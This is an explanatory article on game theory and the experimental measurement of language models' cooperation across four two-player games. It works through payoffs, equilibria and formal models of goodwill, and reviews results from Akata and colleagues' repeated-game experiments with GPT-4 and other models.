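# Do language models cooperate consistently across the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, chicken and coordination games?

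## The games, and what counts as cooperating in each

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Economists, psychologists and biologists have used its simplest games for decades to study cooperation, and researchers now use them to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researcher describes the rules and payoffs in a prompt, and the model chooses an option. The model's cooperation rate is the share of its choices that are cooperative. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models and reports cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

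Rates that far apart do not by themselves show that one model is generally more cooperative than another. Whether a model that cooperates in one game will also cooperate in a game with different incentives is largely a question for experiments. The answer also depends partly on definitions, because "cooperating" refers to different kinds of act in different games, and in one of the best-known games no single act counts as cooperating.

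Researchers also decide which option to label as cooperation, and they often leave that label out of the prompt. For example, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) calls the two options F and J so that the wording does not steer the choice.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

Each game here has two players with two possible actions each, and both choose at the same moment. That makes four outcomes, and a payoff matrix lists what each player gets in each of them. When the game looks the same from both sides (a symmetric game), four numbers describe it completely. Write C for cooperating and D for defecting:

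- R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate.
- S, the "sucker's payoff", goes to a player who cooperates alone.
- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects alone.
- P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made these letters widely known through the tournaments of computer programs that he ran around 1980.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing their own strategy while the other's stays fixed. Such a pair is stable, but it is not necessarily good for either player. The equilibrium is pure if both players choose with certainty and mixed if they choose at random with set probabilities. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other's two actions pay the same on average; if one action paid more, the other player would always choose it. The mathematician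 John Nash proved that every game of this kind has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed.

### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Marshall's *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games* takes the usual values, 5, 3, 1 and 0, from Axelrod. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
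| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A purely self-interested player therefore defects whatever the other does. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it leaves each player with 1 when both could have had 3.

The cooperative action is easy to identify here, because it lowers a player's own score by 1 or 2 points, depending on the other's choice, and raises the other player's by 3 or 4. Marshall notes that researchers usually add one more condition, T + S < 2R. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. With these payoffs, taking turns would average 2.5 points each per round, so steady cooperation, at 3, is the best the pair can do.

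The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. The payoffs are ordered R > T ≥ P > S, here 4, 3, 2 and 0.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag (cooperate)** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare (defect)** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, the self-interested choice depends on what the other player does. If the other hunts stag, a player earns 4 from stag and 3 from hare. If the other hunts hare, the player earns 0 from stag and 2 from hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria. Let p be the probability that the other hunts stag. Stag then earns 4p on average and hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so a self-interested player hunts stag only if it thinks p is above 2/3. A player with no idea what the other will do, who sets p at 1/2, expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare,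 and so hunts hare. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium "risk dominant" for this reason. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses a stag hunt with the same feature to argue that players may understand the payoffs perfectly and still fail to cooperate.

Hunting stag is clearly the cooperative action, but it requires no sacrifice, only enough confidence in the other player. *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents* (2024), which tests language models on this game, describes hunting hare as the selfish option. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because a player who hunts hare when the partner is willing to hunt stag gets 3 instead of 4. A thoroughly selfish player therefore hunts stag if they trust the partner's judgement, and a well-meaning player who is nervous hunts hare.

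### Chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can yield or go straight. The order of payoffs is T > R > S > P, here 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| | Other yields | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield (cooperate?)** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight (defect?)** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A self-interested driver does best by doing the opposite of the other, going straight if the other yields (4 instead of 3) and yielding if the other goes straight (1 instead of 0). The game has two pure equilibria, each with one driver yielding, and each driver prefers the one where the other yields. It also has a mixed equilibrium. If the other driver yields with probability p, yielding earns 1 + 2p on average and going straight earns 4p, which are equal at p = 1/2. Two self-interested drivers with no way to settle who yields would therefore each yield half the time and crash in a quarter of their meetings.

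There is a decent case for calling yielding cooperative. It spares both drivers the crash, and with these payoffs mutual yielding gives the largest total, 6 against 5 when only one yields. It fits the definition of cooperation in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016), which is the choice that promotes the general interest. It also meets a stricter definition in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), which sets two conditions for calling a pair of actions "cooperate" and "defect". Mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection. And when the other player switches from defecting to cooperating, a player must never do worse, and must do better for at least one of their own actions. The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken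 all meet both conditions.

Yielding can also be selfish. Marshall points out that when one driver in chicken exploits the other, the outcome is an equilibrium, because the exploited driver would fall from 1 to 0 by going straight too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the exploited player would gain by defecting. A player who yields to a bully every round of chicken therefore gets a perfect cooperation rate just by protecting its own payoff.

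The size of this effect depends on how many points the drivers lose in a crash. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses a chicken game in which each driver loses 10 points in a crash and can otherwise win or lose at most 1. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each driver yields 90 per cent of the time, and most of the models tested began at about that rate. Yielding is usually counted as cooperation, so these models look extremely cooperative, but avoiding the 10-point loss would be enough to explain how often they yield.

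Mutual yielding is also not always the best joint outcome. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a benchmark of high-stakes scenarios built on these games, found that in their chicken scenarios it often only ties, on total payoff, with an outcome in which one side concedes. If T in the matrix above rises from 4 to 6, the game is still chicken, but two drivers who take turns going straight average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would get by always yielding. Taking turns is then the best they can do together, but a count of yields would score it as half defection. *How individuals learn to take turns* classifies the symmetric games by whether cooperation means both players doing the same thing at once or taking turns. In the repeated stag hunt it always means doing the same thing, whereas in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma it can mean either, depending on the payoffs.

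### Battle of the sexes

In the battle of the sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky, neither action counts as cooperative in itself. In Akata and colleagues' version, a couple wants to spend an evening together, but the wife prefers football and the husband prefers ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, both get 0. The wife chooses the row in the payoff matrix.

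| | Husband: football | Husband: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Wife: football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Wife: ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

A self-interested player goes wherever it expects the partner to go. Both matching outcomes are equilibria and give the couple the same total payoff of 17.

Neither action in this game clearly counts as cooperating. Matching the partner describes a pair of choices, so one player cannot do it alone. A player can choose to give way, but if both do, the wife goes to the ballet, the husband goes to the stadium, and each earns 0, the same as if both had insisted. In the letters used above, with giving way as C, the game has T = 10, S = 7 and R = P = 0, so it fails the first condition of Handfield and colleagues' test. Insisting is not a reliable sign of defection either, because if the wife always picks football and the husband always goes along with it, they always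 end up at the same event.

Without a convention, the couple does badly: in the mixed equilibrium they meet on only about 48 per cent of evenings. Let q be the probability that the husband picks football. The wife earns 10q on average from football and 7(1 − q) from ballet, so she is indifferent when 10q = 7(1 − q), which gives q = 7/17. The husband therefore picks ballet, his favourite, with probability 10/17, and by the same reasoning the wife picks football with probability 10/17. They meet at football with probability 10/17 × 7/17 and at the ballet with the same probability, for a total of 140/289. Each earns an average of 70/17, or about 4.1, per round.

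That is poor play. Two people tossing fair coins would match half the time and earn 4.25 each on average, and a player who always gave in to the other would earn 7. Coin-tossing is not an equilibrium, though, because against a fair coin each player would do better by always picking their favourite.

If the game repeats, the two can alternate, football one evening and ballet the next. They then match every time and average 8.5 each, more than double their payoff in the mixed equilibrium. Marshall asks what cooperation would mean in this kind of game, and the answer is an equal share of the largest payoffs available, which requires the players to take turns. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) also treats alternation as a pattern in time, in a closely related game called the Battle of the Exes, where the players must choose different actions and the payoffs are 3 and 2.

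A single round can't show whether a player is alternating. If the wife chooses football, she may be taking her turn or refusing to let the husband have his. Alternation fails if each partner starts with their own favourite and then switches every evening, because they never choose the same event. It also fails if only one partner alternates, as happened when Akata and colleagues paired OpenAI's GPT-4 with a simple alternating program and GPT-4 did not join in.

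Playing well, cooperating and coordinating are different things to measure, and a single rate easily conflates them. Playing well means earning a lot for oneself, as a player does by defecting against a steady cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating means taking the action that serves both players, if the game has one. Coordinating means making choices that fit together. Two players who both hunt hare in the stag hunt have coordinated, though both would earn more by hunting stag.

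### How often the players meet, and whom

In one-shot play, the players meet once, so they cannot return favours, retaliate or take turns. In repeated play, they face the same partner over several rounds and can base each move on what the partner did before. The best-known strategy of this kind, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that all the recent models they tested always defected in one-shot dilemmas, so a cooperation rate from a ten-round game cannot be used as the rate for a single round.

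Whether the players know which round is the last also matters. If they do, a self-interested player defects in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma because the other player can't retaliate afterward. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, leads them to defect in every round back to the first.

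That argument fails when the players don't know which round will be the last. Tewolde and colleagues use the standard method of tossing a weighted coin after every round to decide whether to play another. If the chance of another round is δ, and a player's partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, the payoffs above give the player an expected total of 3/(1 − δ) for always cooperating and 5 + δ/(1 − δ) for defecting from the start. These are equal when δ is 1/2. Above that, cooperating earns more, so even a purely selfish player has reason to cooperate with such a partner.

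Studies also differ in the opponent a model faces. In self-play a model plays a copy of itself, and in cross-play it plays a different model. Some studies also use simple programmed opponents, such as one that always defects. Self-play is convenient, but two copies share their habits, and Cobben and colleagues found that pairs of different models reached the best joint outcome less often than pairs of copies, by 6 percentage points on average. Kundu and colleagues raise a deeper problem with self-play. A model that knows it faces its own copy might reason that the copy will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Cooperating then looks sensible even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, though philosophers dispute that reasoning. Similarity can also prevent coordination. In the battle of the sexes, two copies that both insist on their own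 favourite option never coordinate, while either could do so with a partner that gives way.

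## Theory: why one fixed disposition gives different cooperation rates

A model could defect in every prisoner's dilemma and hunt stag in every stag hunt while having the same goals and expectations in both games. Its cooperation rate would be 0 per cent in the first game and 100 per cent in the second. Whether to call the model consistent depends on whether consistency refers to its cooperation rate or to its goals and expectations.

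### Three meanings of "consistent"

A player is absolutely consistent if it cooperates at the same rate in every game. An absolutely consistent model that cooperates in 70 per cent of its prisoner's dilemmas would also hunt stag in 70 per cent of its stag hunts. Testing this takes only one player, several games and enough repetitions to estimate the rate in each.

Rank-order consistency means that the players who cooperate more than others in one game also do so in the next, even if everyone's rate goes up or down. Suppose one model cooperates in 20 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and 60 per cent of stag hunts, and another in 40 and 90 per cent. Neither has a constant rate, but the second model cooperates more than the first in both games. Testing this requires a group of players to face the same games under the same conditions, and the usual statistic is a correlation between their ranks.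 *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, uses this method across five contexts, correlating the ranks for each pair and averaging the results. It also measures "ipsative" stability, which concerns the order of one individual's own values. The equivalent for games would be whether a model always cooperates more in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, regardless of how it compares with other models.

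A player's decision rule is consistent if the same rule, applied to the payoffs, accounts for the player's choices in all games. A rule such as "choose whatever gives the two players the largest total" can produce very different cooperation rates from game to game. Testing for a rule requires choices at many different payoffs. It also requires some measure of what the player expects the partner to do, since most rules depend on those expectations.

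Personality psychologists have argued over similar distinctions for decades. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, review a long line of research on whether people keep their rank from one situation to the next, which typically found low but nonzero correlations. They argue that this variation can itself be a stable part of someone's personality. Their main evidence comes from a summer camp where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each and recorded how they behaved in five kinds of situation. One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than the others when another child made a friendly approach. This pattern, which a single aggressiveness score would have hidden, correlated at 0.89 between two separate sets of occasions.

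A stable pattern of this kind is still weaker evidence than a decision rule, because observers can learn the pattern only by seeing the child in each situation. A rule should also predict behaviour in situations nobody has observed.

A single cooperation score needs at least rank-order consistency, which means that models keep the same order across games even if their rates change. Suppose one model cooperates in 70 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and another in 10 per cent. Someone who picks the first model for a different kind of task because of those rates assumes that it will also cooperate more in that task.

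### A weight on the other player's payoff

The simplest mathematical description of a cooperative disposition is a weight, α, on the other player's payoff. The player chooses whatever maximises

own payoff + α × other player's payoff.

A player with α = 0 is purely selfish, and a player with α = 1 values the partner's points as much as its own. Researchers write this weight in different ways. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) gives the partner's payoff a weight of δ and the player's own a weight of 1 − δ, so α = δ/(1 − δ). *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) compares four such formulas and gives the conversions between them.

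In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section (5, 3, 1 and 0), cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if α is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5α and defecting is worth 1 + α, so cooperating is better if α is above 1/4. Cooperating with a defector takes less goodwill because the player gives up only 1 point and the partner gains 4, whereas with a cooperator the player gives up 2 and the partner gains 3.

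A player whose weight lies between 1/4 and 2/3 therefore does the opposite of what it expects from its partner, as a selfish driver does in chicken. Salahshour and Couzin call such players conditional defectors. If the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4.5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator falls to 1/9, below the 1/4 still needed to cooperate with a defector. A player whose disposition stays fixed at α = 0.2 always defects at the old payoffs, but at the new ones it cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors.

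In the stag hunt (4, 3, 2 and 0), joining a partner who hunts stag is worth 4 + 4α, against 3 for hare, so it takes no goodwill. Hunting stag alone is worth 3α, against 2 + 2α for joining the partner in hunting hare. That takes α above 2, meaning that the player values the partner's points more than twice as much as its own. For any lower weight the choice depends on p, the probability that the partner hunts stag. The two options are worth the same when

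p = (2 − α) / (3 + 3α).

This gives 2/3 for a selfish player, as in the previous section, 1/3 for α = 1/2 and 1/6 for α = 1. Goodwill makes a player much more willing to risk hunting stag. But even a player with α = 1 hunts hare if it is sure that the partner will, because the pair then gets 4 points in total, compared with 3 if the player hunts stag alone.

In chicken (4, 3, 1 and 0), yielding to a driver who goes straight is worth 1 + 4α and crashing is worth 0, so every player with α of 0 or more yields. Against a driver who yields, yielding is worth 3 + 3α and going straight is worth 4 + α, so yielding is better if α is above 1/2. At α = 1, yielding is better against either move, by 6 to 5 if the other driver yields and by 5 to 0 if the other goes straight. Below 1/2 there is a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver yields with probability (1 + 4α)/(2 + 2α). That probability is 50 per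 cent for selfish drivers (α = 0), 80 per cent at α = 1/4 and 100 per cent at α = 1/2.

A modest amount of goodwill therefore has a large effect on the yielding rate in this version of chicken. It has almost no effect in the version that Kundu and colleagues use, which has a 10-point crash. Raising α from 0 to 1/2 in that version moves the equilibrium rate only from 90 to about 97 per cent, so the yielding rate can barely distinguish a selfish model from a fairly generous one.

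In the battle of the sexes, going to the football together is worth 10 + 7α to the wife, and going to the ballet together is worth 7 + 10α. At α = 1, both are worth 17 to her and to her husband. They no longer disagree about which event is better, but they still don't know which to choose. If each picks at random, they meet half the time. The selfish couple in the previous section met about 48 per cent of the time, so complete goodwill raises the rate by less than 2 percentage points.

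The table shows how large α must be before a player prefers to cooperate. It leaves out the battle of the sexes, where neither action counts as cooperating.

| | Partner will cooperate | Partner will defect | Both equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | above 2/3 | above 1/4 | above 3/7 |
| **Stag hunt** | 0 is enough | above 2 | above 1/5 |
| **Chicken** | above 1/2 | 0 is enough | above 0 |

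Suppose a player has α = 0.3 and always treats its partner's two actions as equally likely. It defects in the prisoner's dilemma, hunts stag in the stag hunt and yields in chicken. In the battle of the sexes it picks its own favourite, because 10 + 7α is more than 7 + 10α. Its cooperation rates in the first three games are 0, 100 and 100 per cent, even though its weight and belief are the same in each. Low absolute consistency therefore does not show that a model lacks a stable disposition.

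### Goodwill, beliefs and conventions

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons to defect. Greed, the wish to exploit a cooperator, exists when T > R. Fear, the wish to avoid being the only cooperator, exists when P > S. The prisoner's dilemma has both, chicken has only greed, and the stag hunt has only fear.

Goodwill can overcome both in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player with α above 2/3 cooperates whatever it believes about its partner. In the stag hunt, a player still needs some confidence that its partner will hunt stag, and goodwill only lowers how much. Salahshour and Couzin's model largely avoids this difficulty because its players know each other's weights exactly and always play an equilibrium. A language model facing an anonymous opponent has no such information.

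The couple in the battle of the sexes lack a convention, a rule that both players know and expect each other to follow, such as "football first, then take turns". Marshall groups this game with chicken as a "pre-emption" game, in which each player wants to claim the better outcome first and both do badly if both try. If neither tries, considerate drivers in chicken do well without any agreement because both get their second-best payoff, but considerate partners in the battle of the sexes end up at different events.

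Chicken can also require a convention. In the variant from the previous section where going straight alone has a payoff of 6, a driver with α = 1 who expects the other to yield should go straight, because the combined payoff is then 7 instead of 6. Two perfectly impartial drivers would therefore have to work out which of them yields.

Apt and Schäfer's "selfishness level" also shows the same gap. It is the smallest multiple of the total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the best joint outcome an equilibrium. For the matrices here, it is 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in chicken and 0 in both the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes. A level of 0 means that the best outcome is already an equilibrium for selfish players. The measure doesn't capture whether players will find that equilibrium, and well-meaning players can fail badly in both of those games.

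Differences in belief can change how players rank on cooperation from one game to another, as well as how often they cooperate, even if each player's α and beliefs stay fixed. If players differed only in α, one with a higher α would never cooperate less than one with a lower α, because raising α makes cooperating more attractive relative to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. But suppose one player has α = 0.8 and expects partners to cooperate 10 per cent of the time in every game, while another has α = 0 and expects them to cooperate 90 per cent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first player cooperates and the second defects. In the stag hunt, the first player hunts hare, because it would need to put the chance of a stag-hunting partner above 22 per cent to hunt stag. The second player's threshold is 67 per cent, so it hunts stag.

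So a failure of rank-order consistency would make a single score useless for comparing models, but it wouldn't prove that the models have no stable dispositions. To test for those, researchers would have to measure goodwill and beliefs separately. They can measure goodwill with a non-strategic task, in which the model divides money between itself and someone who has no say. They can measure beliefs by asking the model what it expects its partner to do.

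In *Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel gave 219 psychology students a money-dividing task of this kind and had them play several games, including a version of the stag hunt. They reasoned that if the same conflict between self and others lies behind all the games, then people's choices in different games should be substantially related, their concern for others should predict their choices in each game, and that concern should explain why the choices are related. The relations between games were mostly weak, and concern for others explained almost none of them. The researchers therefore doubted that every game brings out the same conflict. Their doubt is reasonable given the algebra above, though differences in beliefs could produce weak relations even among people whose concern for others never changed.

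### Other accounts with few parameters

A weight on the partner's payoff is only one way to describe a disposition. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues set out several rival theories and suggest that one way to decide between them is to have the same participants play games with different incentives. The theories make quite different predictions for the four games here.

One rival is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2006) tests a well-known version by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Strictly, this version has two parameters, since people may mind being behind more than being ahead. Here a is the number of points a player would give up to avoid being 1 point behind, and b is the number it would give up to avoid being 1 point ahead.

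In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator is then worth 5 − 5b, so a player with b above 0.4 prefers to cooperate and get 3. Cooperating with a defector is worth −5a, and no inequity-averse player would choose that over the 1 from defecting. A moderate altruist, as modeled by α, does the reverse, cooperating with defectors and exploiting cooperators. The theories differ even more sharply in chicken. Yielding to a driver who goes straight leaves a player 3 points behind, which is worth 1 − 3a, while a crash leaves both with 0. A player with a above 1/3 would therefore rather crash, whereas an altruist would always yield.

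These predictions are easier to check when the partner moves first, because the second player doesn't have to guess what the partner will do. Blanco and colleagues included a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, with payoffs of 17, 14, 10 and 7 dollars. In that game, an altruist prefers to cooperate if α is above 3/7 and to defect if it is below, whatever the partner did. A player who returns cooperation and punishes defection must therefore care about something other than the partner's payoff, such as equality or how the partner has behaved.

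A player can be risk-averse without caring about its partner. The most extreme form of risk aversion is the maximin rule, which picks the action with the better worst case. In the stag hunt this means hunting hare, and in chicken it means backing down, as *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) notes. Milder risk aversion favours the same actions. If a player values points by their square root, so that each extra point matters less than the one before, it hunts stag only if it thinks its partner is more than 84 per cent likely to do the same, compared with 67 per cent for a risk-neutral player. In chicken it goes straight only if it thinks the other driver is more than 79 per cent likely to yield, compared with 50 per cent for a risk-neutral player.

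Risk aversion therefore raises the cooperation rate in chicken and lowers it in the stag hunt. Among players who differed only in their attitude to risk, those who cooperated most in chicken would cooperate least in the stag hunt. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues use this to measure people's risk aversion, as the share of a person's choices in the two games that are either cooperating in chicken or defecting in the stag hunt. Risk aversion does not affect cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

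The last rival explanation attributes differences in cooperation to how many steps ahead a player reasons. In the simplest version, a zero-step player chooses at random, a one-step player picks the best reply to a zero-step player, a two-step player picks the best reply to a one-step player, and so on. Every player above zero steps defects in the prisoner's dilemma and hunts hare in the stag hunt. Hare is the best reply both to a random partner and to another hare hunter, so extra steps of reasoning do not help the pair reach the better equilibrium, where both hunt stag.

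In the battle of the sexes, a one-step player picks its own favourite event, a two-step player picks the other player's favourite, and the choice keeps alternating with each further step. Two players who reason the same number of steps, as two copies of one model presumably do, therefore always choose different events. In chicken, the choice also alternates if a one-step player prefers one action, but with the payoffs used here that player is indifferent.

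| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruism (α = 1)** | cooperates | hunts stag if p is above 1/6 | yields | likes both matches equally |
| **Strong inequity aversion** | copies the partner's expected move | copies the partner's expected move | yields to a yielder, may prefer a crash to losing | usually prefers its own favourite |
| **Maximin** | defects | hunts hare | yields | no guidance |
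| **More steps of reasoning** | defects | hunts hare | flips with each step | flips with each step |

A model's behavior in one game is rarely enough to tell which account in this table fits it. Yielding in chicken is consistent with every row, and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is consistent with most of them.

### Can a utility function explain everything?

If researchers can choose the utility function and the beliefs after seeing the results, they can attribute almost any behaviour to a stable disposition, and the claim of consistency becomes empty.

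The objection is correct about fitting, and the altruism model shows how serious it is. A player with α = 0.4 cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is below 43 per cent, hunts stag if it thinks the chance of a stag-hunting partner is above 38 per cent, and yields in chicken unless it is more than 93 per cent sure that the other driver will yield. In the battle of the sexes, the wife goes to the football if she thinks the chance of finding her husband there is above 46 per cent. If beliefs can differ between games, this one weight can therefore explain all 16 possible patterns of choices across the four games.

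The choice of utility function gives a researcher still more freedom. Xu and colleagues apply the weight to the logarithm of each player's payoff, which gives extra importance to whoever has less. When T is above R, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a weight of log(T/R) / log(R/S). This formula requires positive payoffs. If one adds 1 point to every payoff in the chicken matrix to make them positive, the threshold is 0.32, and if one adds 10, it is 0.44. With ordinary payoffs it is 1/2 in both cases, because Apt and Schäfer prove that adding a constant doesn't change their measure. A researcher who switches between points and logarithms can therefore move a player from one side of the threshold to the other without any new evidence.

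A utility function has to predict choices in games that the researcher did not use to fit it. Once the weight α and the beliefs are fixed, it rules out many combinations of choices. For example, a player with the same α and the same belief about its partner in both games will never cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and go straight in chicken. For any α up to 1, yielding has at least as large an advantage in chicken as cooperating has in the prisoner's dilemma, and for any higher α the player always yields. A language model that made this pair of choices would count against the account unless it expected very different behaviour from its partners in the two games, which researchers can ask about before they see its choices.

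Blanco and colleagues ran this kind of test with people. They recruited 72 participants and kept the 61 whose answers allowed an estimate. They used a bargaining game and an allocation game to measure how much each person disliked being behind and being ahead, then used the estimates to predict how the same people would play the sequential prisoner's dilemma and a game where players contribute to a shared fund. The predictions worked fairly well for the group but much less well for individuals. In the final version, published in 2011, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann suggested that the model captures different motives in different games, and that those motives are only weakly related within the same person.

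With language models too, a theory can predict the group average without predicting what each model does. Suppose half of a set of models cooperate in one game and half cooperate in another. A theory that predicts one half in both games fits the averages perfectly, even if every model that cooperated in the first game defected in the second. To conclude that a particular model has a stable decision rule, researchers would need to fit the rule to that model's choices in some games and predict its choices in others. The prediction should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as the average rate of all models in the new game. Otherwise the rule may only describe how the incentives affect all models.

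## Repeated games in the laboratory: the prisoner's dilemma against battle of the sexes

Akata and colleagues had the same language models play ten rounds each of the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes with the same kind of prompt, so their experiment tests fairly directly whether a model's behaviour in one game carries over to the other. Their 2023 preprint covers OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The final version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, adds Anthropic's Claude 2, Meta's Llama 2 70B and an experiment with human players. All five models are now old, and they had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

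Akata and colleagues' results don't support the claim that language models cooperate readily. Their models earned a lot of points in games like the prisoner's dilemma, but a player can do that by defecting. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), concludes that models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly". Its other evidence for ready cooperation includes a study by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do, though the textbook also mentions that GPT-4 was unforgiving.

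### Six families of games

The researchers turned each payoff matrix into a few sentences of rules and called the two options J and F. In each round, they gave a model the rules and the history of play, then asked it to choose an option. They set the temperature to 0 so that a model always gave its most probable answer. Each model played ten rounds against every other model and against itself, in both roles, and was told the number of rounds in advance.

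They describe 144 games with two players and two options, which they sort into six families, and report 1,224 ten-round matches. That total fits the three original models, which make nine pairings once both roles are counted. The 63 matches in the prisoner's dilemma family would then come from only seven different matrices. (The same division gives 136 matrices overall, slightly fewer than 144.)

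The table shows the scores of GPT-4 and of the five models as a group in each family of games, as a percentage of the most points a player could have earned.

| Family | What the games are like | Matches | GPT-4 | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Win–win** | One outcome is best for both | 324 | 99 | 95 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma family** | Self-interest leads to a poor joint result | 63 | 87 | 82 |
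| **Unfair** | One player can always come out ahead | 171 | 84 | 76 |
| **Cyclic** | No stable pair of choices | 162 | 81 | 72 |
| **Biased** | Both gain by matching but prefer different options | 396 | 80 | 72 |
| **Second-best** | The best joint outcome is each player's second choice | 108 | 76 | 63 |

GPT-4 had the highest score in every family of games, and it did better in the prisoner's dilemma family than in the biased games, which include the battle of the sexes. Akata and colleagues found the first result surprising because people find the prisoner's dilemma hard. The results by family do not report the stag hunt or chicken separately, so we can learn little about those games from them.

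### What the score measures

The researchers calculated the score by dividing a player's points by the total it would have earned if both players had done whatever was best for that player in every round. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player therefore does best by defecting in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates, and two players who cooperate in every round score only 80 per cent.

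In the battle of the sexes, a player earns the most, 10 points a round, by getting its favourite outcome every time. Perfect alternation earns an average of 8.5 points a round, or only 85 per cent of that maximum.

| Every round, or on average | Player's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperate** | 80% | 80% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma: both defect** | 50% | 50% |
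| **Prisoner's dilemma: player defects, partner cooperates** | 100% | 0% |
| **Battle of the sexes: both choose the player's favourite** | 100% | 70% |
| **Battle of the sexes: the two alternate** | 85% | 85% |
| **Battle of the sexes: the two never match** | 0% | 0% |

A player can therefore score above 80 per cent in this prisoner's dilemma only by exploiting its partner. In the battle of the sexes, a player can score above 85 per cent only by getting its favourite more often than its partner does. The score is a reasonable measure of how well a player does for itself, but a bad measure of cooperation because a fair result scores below 100 per cent.

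Scores from different families are also hard to compare, because the best joint outcome is worth more in some families than in others. In a win–win game, both players can reach 100 per cent. In the preprint's example of a second-best game, the best joint outcome gives each player 3 points out of 4, or 75 per cent. GPT-4's lowest family score, 76 per cent, is about what two players would get by reaching that outcome every time, so it doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 played those games badly.

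Similarly, the average score across the prisoner's dilemma family isn't a reliable measure of performance in the prisoner's dilemma itself. The five models, all playing one another, averaged 82 per cent across the family, but no pair can average more than 80 per cent in the matrix above. Some of the other games in the family must therefore allow higher scores.

### GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma

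Akata and colleagues had the models play the version of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 against each other and against three simple programs. One program always cooperates, one always defects, and one defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. The table gives GPT-4's results when it was the first player.

| GPT-4's partner | Rounds in which GPT-4 defected | GPT-4's points |
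|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 0 | 80 |
| **Another GPT-4** | 0 | 80 |
| **Llama 2** | 0 | 80 |
| **GPT-3** | 0 | 80 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 8 | 83 |
| **Defects once, then cooperates** | 9 | 90 |
| **Claude 2** | 7 | 43 |
| **Always defects** | 9 | 45 |

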